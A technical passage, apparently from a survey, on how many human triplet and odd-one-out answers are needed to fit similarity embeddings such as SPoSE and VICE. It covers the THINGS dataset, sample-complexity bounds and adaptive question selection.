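| Collection | Method | Accuracy on new answers | Dimensions | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | VICE | 63.8% | 44 | 87% |
| | SPoSE | 63.7% | 52 | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | VICE | 55.9% | 21 | 77% |
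| | SPoSE | 56.2% | 22 | 72% |
| 36 foods | VICE | 69.3% | 5 | 87% |
| | SPoSE | 69.8% | 16 | 63% |

The two methods predicted about equally well when they had plenty of answers. The comparison used an early version of THINGS with about 1.5 million answers. Trained on only 5 percent of those answers, or roughly 70,000, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE did much better. At 10 percent, the quality of SPoSE's results varied widely with the random start and the choice of answers, while VICE's stayed steady.

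"Small" here means few answers relative to the number of items. The food collection had only 7,140 possible questions, and the researchers trained on fewer than half of them, yet SPoSE predicted new answers as well as VICE did, though it used three times as many dimensions. VICE seems the better default for a new collection because it does much better than SPoSE when answers are scarce and almost as well when they aren't.

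### Choosing the number of dimensions

With SPoSE and VICE, researchers set a generous maximum number of dimensions and the method removes the surplus. The number that remains depends on the amount of data. SPoSE found 49 dimensions in the first 1.45 million THINGS answers and 66 in the full collection. Hebart, Contier and colleagues had predicted the increase by fitting SPoSE to subsets of up to 1.4 million answers and drawing a curve through the results. They estimated that the number would level off at about 67.5, with a 95 percent interval from 62 to 75.

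The extra dimensions did not improve overall accuracy, which was 64.6 percent for the older embedding and 64.1 percent for the new one, but they did help with finer distinctions. The new embedding better matched seven of eight existing sets of similarity ratings for items within one category, such as animals or vehicles. A buyer who only needs to tell animals from tools can therefore accept fewer dimensions than one who needs to tell desserts apart.

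Most triplet methods require the researcher to choose the number of dimensions in advance. The penalty on the training answers is a poor guide, because it keeps falling as dimensions are added, even when the extra ones only fit mistakes in the answers. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, suggest fitting many embeddings to random subsets of the answers and choosing the number of dimensions at which they agree most. The embeddings disagree more when there are too few dimensions, because the subsets pull the points in conflicting directions, and when there are too many, because the answers constrain the points' positions too loosely. In a simulation with 50 points in three dimensions and noisy answers, the training penalty kept falling beyond three dimensions, but disagreement between the embeddings was lowest at three.

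Researchers who want to compare two embeddings sometimes give them the same number of dimensions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses the crowd kernel to fit an embedding to language models' answers, with the same number of dimensions as the human embedding. This makes the comparison simpler, but it could hide a difference in how many dimensions each set of answers needs.

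In theory, using too few dimensions can make an embedding far less accurate. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, prove that some sets of triplets fit perfectly in D dimensions, but that no embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions can fit them much better than guessing. Their proof uses triplets with random answers, which have no pattern for a smaller embedding to capture. Accuracy should usually decline more gradually with people's answers, which do have patterns. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite experiments with text embedding models in which randomly removing up to half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10 percent, while removing about 90 percent caused a sharp drop.

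### Testing the fit

The basic test of an embedding is whether it predicts answers not used to fit it. If researchers use some of those answers to choose λ or the number of dimensions, they need a further set for the final test. Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE to 90 percent of their main collection and used the other 10 percent to choose λ. For the final test, they put each of 1,000 new questions to about 25 people. The embedding predicted 63.7 percent of the answers. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67.3 percent.

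Repeated questions also show whether the predicted probabilities are right. If 60 percent of people pair the tomato with the milk, a model that predicts 60 percent is better than one that predicts 95 percent, although both get the most common answer right. Anyone who plans to use the embedding to represent disagreement should check the probabilities as well as accuracy.

New questions about familiar pairs are a fairly easy test. For a harder one, Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects from different categories and removed every training answer that involved two of them. They then collected answers to all 17,296 possible questions about these objects. SPoSE predicted 59.2 percent of the individual answers. The correlation between how often people put each pair together and how often SPoSE predicted they would was 0.90, since averaging over many answers removes much of the noise. An embedding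 can therefore predict the average similarity of two objects well but often fail to predict one person's choice.

### How certain the positions are

An embedding can have a good overall score even when some items' positions are little better than guesses, perhaps because those items appeared in few questions. Lohaus and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. They draw 40 percent of the triplets at random, fit an embedding to them and repeat this 20 times. They then rotate and resize the embeddings to match one another as closely as possible. If an item lands in nearly the same place each time, the answers determine its position well.

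The same embeddings show how certain a comparison is. Suppose the distance from i to j averages 2.0 across the embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the distance from i to k averages 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Lohaus and colleagues divide the difference between the averages by the sum of the standard deviations, which gives 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. On a normal curve, that is an 84 percent probability that i is closer to j than to k. A researcher can withhold a prediction when the probability is too close to 50 percent. In simulations, stricter thresholds led to fewer predictions and fewer errors.

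These estimates don't show whether the model itself is wrong. If similarity in some domain doesn't behave like distance, all 20 embeddings may be misleading in the same way. The estimates may also understate the uncertainty if the researcher samples triplets one by one, because a single worker may have supplied many of them. Sampling workers instead, and keeping all of each worker's triplets together, would show how much the embedding depends on who took part.

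### What the names of dimensions show

After fitting, researchers usually give each dimension a name, such as "animal" or "made of metal", based on the items with the highest weights on it. This would make little sense for an ordinary map based on distance, because rotating the map changes every coordinate but none of the distances, so the directions of its axes are arbitrary. The axes of a SPoSE embedding are less arbitrary, because rotating it would usually make some weights negative, which the method doesn't allow, or increase their total, which it penalizes. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of runs with about 49 dimensions each and could closely match an average of 39 dimensions.

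Some evidence suggests that the names are reasonable. One author named all 66 dimensions of the full THINGS embedding. The same author had named the earlier 49, and those names mostly agreed with the ones study participants chose. Zheng and colleagues also predicted the objects' weights on each dimension from 5,929 features that people had listed in separate research, such as "is red" and "made of wood". The median correlation between predicted and actual weights was 0.58, so the listed features account for much, but far from all, of a typical dimension.

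A dimension's name doesn't show that people were thinking of that property when they answered. If red objects in the photographs are often fruit, a dimension called "red" may partly reflect fruit. SPoSE tends to merge similar dimensions, which makes such mixtures more likely. One of the original 49 dimensions combined being green with being a plant, and it split in two only when the researchers added more data. A researcher could test whether colour affects the answers by showing people the same object in different colours.

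The dimensions are also not a definitive list of human concepts. VICE and SPoSE produced different numbers of dimensions from the same answers. Those answers came from American online workers, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a chef might classify food differently.

### How much the choice of algorithm matters

Embedding algorithms have had a reputation for being unpredictable. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) warned that the result often depends on the random start, and that the number of dimensions and the noise in the answers matter too. From some starts, the algorithm may settle on a local optimum, a map that no small movement improves although a quite different map would fit better. The paper recommended analysing the comparisons without an embedding.

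Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019) ran ten algorithms in about 500 experiments on 15 datasets for *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, the broadest comparison of triplet methods. They calculated the triplet answers from known positions, so they could check each map against those positions. Most methods that adjust the coordinates directly did not seem to get stuck in poor local optima. Soft ordinal embedding satisfied nearly all the training triplets on every dataset. When there was little noise, it consistently matched or beat every other method at recovering the original positions.

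The original versions of generalised non-metric scaling and the crowd kernel usually performed worst. They adjust a table of dot products for all pairs of items rather than the items' coordinates, and the table became too large to use beyond about 10,000 items. A version of the crowd kernel that adjusts the coordinates did better. More elaborate methods, including a neural network that took much longer to run, were not consistently better.

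With moderate or high noise, soft ordinal embedding lost its lead and performed about as well as stochastic triplet embedding, t-STE and the coordinate version of the crowd kernel. Crowdsourced answers are probably this noisy. Tamuz and colleagues found that two people agreed on 68 percent of random triplets of ties from an online shop and 58 percent of triplets of letters. If people split in the same proportion on every question, those figures would mean that 20 to 30 percent of answers went against the majority. For such data, the choice among these four methods should matter little, and a method that predicts probabilities is more useful than one that doesn't. Vankadara and colleagues did not test SPoSE or VICE, and their simulated noise was random, whereas real people may disagree systematically.

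Researchers with a complete table of ratings can choose between metric and non-metric scaling. Metric scaling places items on a map so that the distances between them approximate the numbers in the table, while non-metric scaling approximates only the order of those numbers. Damrich and Kobak (2026) show in *Stochastic Non-Metric MDS for Noisy High-Dimensional Data* that using only the order can preserve much more information when the distances come from data with many irrelevant measurements.

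In their main simulation, 99 points form three groups whose centres are 10 units apart, and each point also has many coordinates of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 noise coordinates, two points in the same group are typically 44.7 units apart and two points in different groups 45.8. A flat map can't reproduce all these nearly equal distances, and metric scaling tends to produce a disc with most points near the edge. Non-metric scaling can stretch the small difference between 44.7 and 45.8, so the groups remain visible as long as noise doesn't scramble the order of the distances. The number of noise coordinates each method can tolerate grows with the square of the distance between the groups for metric scaling and with the fourth power for non-metric scaling.

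The non-metric method also did better on genetic data from 3,450 people. Damrich and Kobak repeatedly picked one person, a second who was genetically close and a third who was more distant. The genetically closer person was nearer to the first on the non-metric map 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent on the metric map. On simpler data, such as small images of digits, the two methods differed little.

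Non-metric scaling used to be slow, but a new program cut the time for 5,000 points from 18 minutes to 18 seconds. The same work also corrected errors in the version in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, so anyone using that version should have release 1.8 or later. The tests did not include triplet methods, and the noise in them came from irrelevant measurements rather than inconsistent people. The results are most relevant to distances computed from an AI model's internal representations, which often have thousands of dimensions. For human ratings, a simpler reason to use only the order is that a step from 2 to 3 on the scale may not mean the same as a step from 6 to 7.

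## How many answers are enough

The number of answers a researcher should buy depends on what the embedding is for. Many researchers want to predict people's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Some want recovery, meaning that the fitted points lie close to the true ones, assuming that people's answers come from distances between points. Others want stable dimensions, so that a fresh set of answers would give the same properties, such as "animal" or "made of metal".

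A map can predict answers well without recovering the true distances. The invented map in the first section has five items, which make 30 different triplets. The tomato can move straight up or down to any height between 1.5 and 3 without changing any of the 30 answers, even though its distance from the milk varies between 1.0 and 2.5. Every map in this range predicts the answers perfectly, so nobody could tell from the answers which map is right.

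### What unlimited comparisons can settle

Even unlimited comparisons can't determine the position, orientation or scale of a whole flat map. But the range of possible positions for the tomato relative to the other items shrinks as the researcher adds items, because each new item brings new comparisons.

Arias-Castro (2015) proved in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* that, with error-free answers to every triplet, any map that agrees with the answers gets closer and closer to the true one as the number of points grows, apart from a shift, rotation, reflection or change of scale. Statisticians call this property consistency. The proof assumes that the true points lie in a single connected region and fill it more and more densely as their number grows. Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg had proved a similar result in 2014 for comparisons between any two pairs, such as whether A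 is closer to B than C is to D.

For these four-item comparisons, Arias-Castro also showed that the error is at most proportional to the largest gap between items, so the result is useful only when the items are close together. If 1,854 items formed an even grid in two dimensions, neighbours would be about 1/43 of the region's width apart. In 66 dimensions, they would be about 0.89 of the width apart, which is too far for the result to be useful. The proof assumes a small, fixed number of dimensions, and the THINGS embedding has far more.

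*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* gives a consistency result for points on a sphere, using cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists of numbers after scaling each to length 1. This setup is closer to SPoSE, the method behind the THINGS embedding, although SPoSE doesn't scale its lists to the same length. These consistency results all assume error-free answers and an ever-growing set of items, so they can't be used to work out how many answers a particular collection needs.

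### A bound on prediction error

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, allowed for mistakes and a limited number of answers. Their model assumes that triplets are drawn at random and that answers are independent. If D(i, j) is the squared distance between items i and j, a person judges i to be closer to j than to k with probability f(D(i, j) − D(i, k)). The link function f converts the difference in squared distance into a probability. The logistic link gives the same rule as stochastic triplet embedding. On the invented map, the squared distance from the tomato is 4 to the milk and 5 to the wine, so under this link a person has a 73 percent chance of judging the tomato to be closer to the milk.

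The theorem compares the average penalty of the fitted map on new questions with that of the true map. The difference is the excess loss. If |S| is the number of triplet answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 8Lγ√(18dn ln n / |S|) + Lγ√(288 ln(2/δ) / |S|)

Here n is the number of items, d is the number of dimensions, and γ is the largest squared distance allowed between any item and the centre of the map. L is the maximum rate at which the penalty changes with the difference in squared distances, which is 1 for the logistic penalty. The first term accounts for the difficulty of learning the whole map, and the second accounts for an unlucky draw of questions.

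The product dn appears because a map of n items in d dimensions has dn coordinates. A complete table of distances has many more entries, but they can all be computed from those coordinates. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many answers.

For the THINGS collection, with 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, dn ln n is 66 × 1,854 × 7.525, or about 921,000. This figure omits the constants, so it is far lower than the number of answers the bound requires. With L and γ equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.05, the bound is about 32,600 / √|S|. Getting the bound on excess loss down to 0.05 then takes about 4 × 10^11 triplet answers, more than 130 times the number of different triplets that 1,854 objects can form.

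The bound is equally unhelpful for the data the researchers had. They fitted the full THINGS embedding to 4.10 million answers, which yield 8.2 million triplets. With the same constants, the bound on excess loss is about 11. A model that gave every answer a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, so its excess loss would be at most 0.69. The theorem therefore shows how the number of answers needed grows with the number of items and dimensions, but not how many answers to collect.

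The theorem also applies only approximately to THINGS. It assumes distances and independent answers, whereas SPoSE uses dot products, and each odd-one-out answer yields two triplets that are right or wrong together.

Jain, Mason and Nowak later showed in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) that the factor d is unnecessary if γ stays fixed, so the number of answers required grows only as n log n. With the constants from the original theorem, this would cut the number for THINGS from about 400 billion to 6.5 billion, which is still twice the number of different triplets. If each added dimension spreads the items further apart, γ rises, and so does the number of answers required.

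### Items that already have features

The bounds above treat every item as an unknown point, so each new item needs new answers. This is a serious problem when comparing chatbot replies, because almost every reply is new. Jain and colleagues analysed the case where a computer has already described each item with p features, such as the numbers an image model produces for a photograph. The researcher then has to learn only how the features combine to make items similar.

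If the features are independent and vary by similar amounts, the number of answers needed grows roughly with dimensions times features (dp) instead of dimensions times items (dn). In simulations with 200 items, it rose linearly with both d and p. For THINGS, with 66 dimensions, using 512 features would reduce the product from about 122,000 to about 34,000. With 4,096 features, the product would be about 270,000, so a researcher would do better to ignore the features and fit the points directly, unless new items were expected.

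Using features also lets the researcher place a new item on the map without asking anyone about it. But this works only if the features reflect what people care about. If people judge replies partly on honesty and none of the features reflect honesty, collecting more answers won't fix that.

### Recovering the true distances

A researcher has to know the link function to get from good predictions to correct distances. Suppose 73 percent of people judge the tomato to be closer to the milk than to the wine. With the logistic link, the squared distances differ by 1. If people were ten times as sensitive to differences in squared distance, the same 73 percent would mean a difference of only 0.1. A large map with the first link and a small map with the second would predict the same answers.

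If the link between distances and answers could also vary from question to question, people might split 55 to 45 over a large difference in distance and 95 to 5 over a small one. The researcher could then learn which distance was larger, but not by how much.

A known link gives the difference between any two squared distances that share an item. These differences determine the squared distances up to one unknown constant, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the differences unchanged. Jain and colleagues proved that this constant can be found from the fact that the points fit in d dimensions, as long as there are more than d + 2 items.

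Three points on a line show why this might work. If they are at 0, 1 and 2, their squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 5, so the distances become 1.41, 1.41 and 2.24. The two short distances now add up to 2.83, more than the long one, so the points form a triangle and no longer fit on a line.

If the link is known, a researcher can therefore recover the map's scale as well as its shape. Only its position and orientation remain unknown. People's inconsistency helps because their answers become more consistent as the difference in distance grows, so the level of consistency shows how large the difference is. Error-free answers would show only which distance was larger.

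The 2016 theorem on recovery applies only in the limit of unlimited answers. For a limited number, the 2017 paper by Jain and colleagues bounds the average squared error in the table of dot products by a multiple of √(γn log n / |S|). Halving the typical error in an entry means quartering the squared error, which could take sixteen times as many answers, while halving the bound on prediction error takes four times as many.

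The multiple is large when some distances differ greatly, because almost everyone then gives the same answer. With the logistic link, a difference of 4 in squared distance produces 98 percent agreement and a difference of 5 produces 99 percent, so it takes many answers to tell the two apart.

In practice, researchers don't know the true link, so they choose one when they choose an embedding method. That choice limits how accurate the recovered distances can be. They can check it by comparing the split of answers to repeated questions with the split the link predicts.

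### How many answers a map can fit by chance

A close fit means little if the embedding could have fitted any set of answers. In a study of embeddings with too few dimensions, Arvanitakis and colleagues generated a million triplets for 4,000 items, with the answers chosen at random. Once the embedding had enough dimensions, it fitted every triplet, so a researcher who looked only at the fit would have concluded that it was perfect.

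Learning theorists measure this flexibility with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers has a map that fits it. To predict new answers reliably, a researcher needs more answers than the VC dimension, by a factor that depends on the accuracy required.

Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* that the VC dimension for triplets is of the order of nd or n², whichever is smaller. The proof counts the patterns of answers that maps can produce. Whether a map satisfies a triplet depends on the sign of a polynomial in the items' coordinates. For m triplets there are m polynomials, but together they involve only nd coordinates, which limits how many patterns of signs they can produce. There are 2^m possible patterns of answers, and when m exceeds some multiple of nd, the maps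 cannot produce them all.

This number of answers is both necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor, for a given level of accuracy. The result applies however the researcher selects the questions, as long as new questions come from the same source. It also holds for cosine similarity and changes only slightly if people pick the closest of several items instead of the closer of two.

For THINGS, the number of objects times the number of dimensions (nd) is about 122,000. If the number of dimensions had no limit, the relevant figure would be n², about 3.4 million. The embedding was fitted to 8.2 million triplets, well above both figures.

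That encouraging comparison leaves out the constant and the required accuracy. When answers are inconsistent, the number of triplets needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is how far the embedding's error rate may exceed that of the best possible embedding. Allowing five extra errors per hundred answers makes ε equal to 0.05 and multiplies nd by 400. That gives 49 million triplets before multiplying by the constant, about six times what the THINGS researchers used. Even that many would guarantee only that the embedding does nearly as well as the best one with the same number of dimensions, which will also make many errors if people often disagree.

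### Questions with a clear answer

Some triplets are easier because one distance is much larger than the other. A triplet has margin α if the larger distance is more than 1 + α times the smaller. On the invented map, the tomato is 2.24 from the wine and 2.0 from the milk, a ratio of 1.12, so this triplet has any margin below 0.12. The tomato is 5.1 from the table, so the triplet that compares the table with the milk has any margin up to about 1.5.

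*Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every triplet has a margin α between 0 and 1, the VC dimension is at most on the order of n/α², regardless of the number of dimensions d. The earlier bound by Alon and colleagues had an extra factor of log n. The new bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor, when α is at least 1/√n and at least 1/√d.

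The proof flattens the map onto a line in a random direction. If two distances differ by a margin of α, the larger one stays larger on the line with probability at least 1/2 + α/5, or 54 percent for a margin of 0.2. Any map that satisfies all the triplets with that margin can therefore be turned into a line that satisfies at least 54 percent of them. But a line has only n coordinates, so it can't fit random answers that well once there are enough answers. Above a multiple of n/α² triplets, some pattern of answers is therefore impossible for any map with margin α, however many dimensions it has.

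The margin lowers the number of answers needed below the order of nd only if n/α² is smaller than nd, so α must be larger than 1/√d. For 66 dimensions, this threshold is about 0.12. The table shows n/α² and nd for THINGS, without their constants.

| Margin α | n/α² | nd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 742,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.1 | 185,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.2 | 46,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.5 | 7,400 | 122,000 |

Because each quantity has its own unknown constant, 0.12 is only a rough threshold, and most questions may not exceed it. In a map with many dimensions, an item tends to be about equally far from most others. If the coordinates in all 66 dimensions were independent and normally distributed, only about a quarter of random triplets would have a margin above 0.12. Real collections contain tighter groups, so the share may be higher, but many of the most important questions have small margins.

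Arvanitakis and colleagues also tested how the number of dimensions affects error, in simulations with a margin of 0.2. They placed points at random in 50 dimensions, then fitted embeddings with 16, 64 or 256. With the number of items and answers held fixed, the error on new triplets was about the same for all three. The result was similar for 5,000 photographs, where the true distances came from an image model's features. A researcher who allows too many dimensions may therefore lose little accuracy on clear questions. The simulations left out close questions and had no wrong answers, so they don't show whether this also holds for crowdsourced answers.

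### Contradictory answers

Collecting enough answers is useful only if an algorithm can find a good map for them. If the answers don't contradict each other, some map satisfies them all, although it may need as many as n − 1 dimensions for n items. Real answers do contradict each other. For example, no map can satisfy three people if one judges the tomato to be closer to the milk than to the wine, another closer to the wine than to the table, and a third closer to the table than to the milk.

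A random map satisfies half of all triplets on average. In their work on too few dimensions, Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to do noticeably better, even when some map satisfies nearly all the triplets. Allowing the algorithm more dimensions doesn't help. The proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved but widely used assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

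The proof relates the problem to ranking, where the task is to take a list of statements such as "A comes before B", some of which contradict one another, and find an order that satisfies as many as possible. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to do noticeably better than a random order. Any such list can be rewritten as triplets by adding one new item and replacing "A comes before B" with "the new item is closer to A than to B". In a map fitted to these triplets, sorting the items by their distance from the new item gives an order that satisfies exactly as many statements as the map satisfies triplets. A reliable method for fitting maps would therefore also be a reliable method for ranking.

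This describes the worst case, and the hard examples are carefully constructed. People's answers have a strong common pattern with scattered mistakes, and the usual algorithms do find useful maps, as THINGS shows. An algorithm can still miss a good map, so a poor fit doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers should try several random starts, and perhaps a second algorithm, before they conclude that the data are at fault or buy more answers.

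### A rule of thumb from simulations

Since the theorems don't give a specific number of answers to collect, researchers often rely on simulations. In *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) scattered points at random in a three-dimensional cube, generated triplets from the true distances and reversed 10 percent of the answers. With 3n log2(n) triplets for n items, the accuracy of the embedding methods stayed about the same as the number of items rose to 300. For 100 items, that is about 2,000 of the 485,100 possible triplets.

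The researchers then used 2,000 triplets per session in an experiment with 100 distorted versions of a landscape photograph. A single session was enough to produce a useful map of the pictures. Pooling four sessions, or about 8,000 triplets, improved accuracy by about five percentage points, and adding more sessions didn't help. This was a fairly easy case, because the pictures differed in only three settings of the distortion software and two dimensions were enough to describe people's answers.

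The rule can give too low a number for a harder dataset, such as THINGS. For its 1,854 objects, 3n log2(n) is about 60,000 triplets, or 30,000 odd-one-out answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that SPoSE did little better than guessing with more than twice that many answers.

A likely reason is that the 3 in the formula suits maps with about three dimensions. The 2016 theorem suggests replacing the 3 with the number of dimensions, d, which gives dn log2(n). For THINGS, that comes to 1.3 million triplets, or about 660,000 odd-one-out answers. In support, Haghiri and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy when they applied the original formula to images of handwritten digits embedded in 20 dimensions. But they didn't test the adjusted formula, and it doesn't allow for answers noisier than those in the simulation. The number it gives is a reasonable size for a first round of collection,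 and the researcher can collect more if the results are still improving.

The simulations also compared ways to use a fixed number of answers. With 100 items, asking 2,000 questions three or five times each and taking the majority answer gave worse predictions than collecting the same total number of answers to randomly chosen questions. With 20 items, which form only 3,420 possible triplets, repeating questions helped slightly when 10 or 20 percent of the answers were wrong, but random questions were better when more were wrong. For a large collection, a researcher should therefore use most of the answers for new questions and repeat only enough questions to measure how consistent people are.

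Another way to reduce the number of answers needed is to compare every item with pairs drawn from a small set of landmark items. Arias-Castro proved that, with error-free answers, a landmark design is consistent even if the number of comparisons per item grows arbitrarily slowly. In the simulations, though, landmarks gave worse predictions than random triplets, except when there were so few answers that neither method did much better than guessing. The next section covers a separate approach, choosing each question based on earlier answers.

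### The THINGS learning curve

The best evidence about large collections comes from THINGS, because the researchers published results at two sizes. The noise ceiling in the table is the highest accuracy any model could reach, given how much people disagree. The researchers estimated it twice for the full collection.

| | First collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out answers | 1.46 million | 4.70 million |
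| Accuracy on new answers | 64.6% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 68.9% | 67.7% and 68.7% |
| Dimensions | 49 | 66 |

A researcher who only wanted to predict answers to random questions could have stopped collecting at 1.46 million, and probably well before that. The remaining gap of about four percentage points below the noise ceiling must have a cause other than too few answers, such as the form of the model.

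The extra 3.24 million answers did help with distinctions within a category. Hebart and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.041, with an uncertainty of 0.007, across the eight sets of ratings described earlier. The gain is small for so many answers, but it would not have appeared in overall accuracy, because random questions rarely compare three objects of the same kind.

Random questions rarely draw all three objects from a given category. If a category contains 100 of the 1,854 objects, the chance that three random objects all belong to it is about 1 in 6,600, so the full collection would include only about 700 such questions. By the 3n log2(n) rule, a separate study of those 100 objects would need about 2,000 triplets, or 1,000 odd-one-out answers, if three dimensions were enough to describe them. Even if it needed ten times as many, it would cost far less than adding millions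 of random questions to the full collection. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of a separate study, because questions that include an object from outside the category also help to place the objects within it. But a researcher who mainly cares about one category should still ask about it directly.

A researcher who wanted a complete list of dimensions needed more than 1.46 million answers, although most of the original dimensions reappeared in the larger embedding. Before collecting the extra answers, Hebart and colleagues predicted that a total of 4.5 to 5 million would yield about 66.5 dimensions, which was very close to the actual number. They concluded that asking more random questions might not be worth the cost.

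The success of that forecast suggests a way to set a budget. A researcher can collect a first batch of answers, fit embeddings to a quarter, a half and all of it, and plot the property they need from the embedding, such as accuracy or the number of dimensions, against the number of answers. For THINGS, a plot of overall accuracy would have supported stopping at 1.46 million answers, while a plot of the number of dimensions supported collecting about three times as many. Even if the number of dimensions levels off, the dimensions themselves may not be stable. To check that, the researcher can split the answers into two halves, fit an embedding to each and count how many dimensions have a close match in the other.

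## Choosing the next comparison from the answers so far

With random sampling, much of the budget goes to questions whose answers give the researcher little information. On the invented map, nearly everyone would judge the tomato to be closer to the milk than to the chair, so a worker's answer adds almost nothing. An answer about whether the tomato is closer to the table or to the chair also adds little, because it would be nearly random. Adaptive sampling is meant to avoid both kinds of question by using the answers already received to choose each new one.

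Adaptive selection should save the most questions when items fall into separate groups, as in Tamuz and colleagues' example of an online shop that sells ties, tie clips and scarves. Suppose there are k groups of equal size, and placing an item within its group takes q questions that compare it with two other members. An adaptive method can find the right group with about k questions and then ask those q, or about k + q per item. Random sampling needs about k²q, because only one random question in k² compares the item with two members of its own group. With 10 groups and q equal to 20, the adaptive method needs about 30 questions per item and random sampling needs about 2,000. The difference should be much smaller in practice, because real groups overlap and questions across groups also carry some information.

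### How the crowd kernel picks a question

The crowd kernel begins with about 10 random triplets per item and fits a map to the answers. In each later round, the algorithm picks one new question for every item, workers answer, and the algorithm refits the map to all the answers so far.

To pick a question about an item, the algorithm treats the positions of the other items as the only possible positions for that item and assigns each a probability. All positions start equally likely. Each earlier answer about the item then raises the probability of the positions that fit it and lowers the rest.

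Suppose a researcher adds fruit juice to the invented map, and the answers so far leave two equally likely positions for it, the wine's and the tomato's. The table shows three possible questions under the crowd kernel's rule with μ set to zero.

| Is the juice closer to… | Chance of the first answer if it is at the wine | If it is at the tomato | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk or table? | 96% | 87% | 0.02 bits |
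| table or chair? | 44% | 49% | 0.002 bits |
| milk or tomato? | 83% | 0% | 0.65 bits |

The last column comes from the formula

expected information = H(average P) − average of H(P)

where P is the chance of the first answer at each position, and H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) measures how uncertain an answer is. The first term is low when the answer is predictable, as with milk or table. The second is high when the answer would be uncertain even if the researcher knew where the juice was, as with table or chair. The best question has an answer that the researcher can't predict but that people would give consistently. If a worker says that the juice is closer to the milk, it must be at the wine's position. If the worker says tomato, the probability of the tomato's position rises from 50 to 86 percent.

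A simpler rule, called uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. Here it would pick the "table or chair" question, which is the least useful of the three.

The rule that turns positions into probabilities also affects which comparison is chosen next. Tamuz and colleagues tried a logistic rule based on dot products, which fitted the answers well but led to poor questions. When an item could be in either of two places, the rule could rank a comparison with two distant items above one with the items in those places. SPoSE also uses dot products, so a researcher who plans to fit SPoSE may need a different model for choosing questions.

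### What it cost in 2011

Tamuz and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers 15 cents for 50 comparisons. These took about two minutes, so the pay was about $4.50 an hour. A fifth of the comparisons were checks with known answers, leaving 40 useful ones. Between 30 and 40 useful comparisons per object were enough, which fits the researchers' estimate of about $0.15 per object.

"Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel" tested the method on 26 letters, 223 flags, 433 floor tiles and 300 products from a tie shop. It judged whether it had collected enough answers with a search game in which the computer tries to identify a secret object after 20 comparisons. Its maps usually had three dimensions, so a collection as varied as THINGS may need many more comparisons per object.

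To compare adaptive with random sampling, the researchers mixed 75 ties, 75 tiles and 75 flags. The computer did as well at the game with 22 triplets per object, 12 of them adaptive, as with 35 random ones, so random sampling needed about 60 percent more answers. The three kinds of object form obvious groups, which favours adaptive sampling. The researchers also didn't expect much benefit from adaptive sampling with very little data, when the map is too poor to guide the choice, or with a great deal, when random questions have covered everything.

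### The promise without noise

With error-free answers, adaptive sampling could in theory save far more. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, proved that any method needs at least on the order of dn log n answers to settle every possible triplet for n items in d dimensions.

The proof adds one item at a time and counts the possible orders of the other items, from nearest to the new item to farthest. On a flat map with 100 items in known positions, a new item can have only about 12 million such orders. Each answer gives at most one bit, so finding the right order takes at least 24 questions. The number of possible orders grows with the number of items and dimensions, and adding up the questions for every item gives dn log n for n items in d dimensions.

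The researchers conjectured, but did not prove, that about this many questions are also enough. Their algorithm uses a question only if the earlier answers leave both responses possible. In simulations with up to 30 items in one to three dimensions, it used far fewer questions than an ordinary sorting method.

Random sampling needs on the order of n³ answers to reach the same goal, which means asking almost every question, because only a few near ties determine an item's exact position and random sampling rarely finds them. But most researchers don't need to resolve every near tie. As the previous section explained, a number of random triplets proportional to nd is enough to predict most answers, so adaptive sampling can save far fewer questions there.

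Noise further reduces the benefit of choosing comparisons from earlier answers, because near ties are also the questions on which people disagree most. If 90 percent of people would give the same answer, one person's answer gives up to 0.53 bits of information about which distance is smaller. If only 55 percent would, it gives up to 0.007 bits, so the researcher needs about 70 times as many answers. Jamieson and Nowak suggest that an algorithm could tolerate errors by asking log n times as many questions, or about 11 times as many for the THINGS objects if the logarithm is to base 2. That assumes each answer is probably right, which is barely true for a near tie.

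### Tests with real workers

The most direct test found that choosing questions based on earlier answers did not reduce the number of answers needed. *NEXT* (Jamieson, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that chooses questions while workers are answering, and uses it to compare random sampling with uncertainty sampling and two methods based on expected information, one of them the crowd kernel's. The items were 30 computer-generated shapes that ranged from smooth to spiky. Each of 400 people answered 50 triplets, and the system assigned each question to a method at random, so each method received about 4,000 answers.

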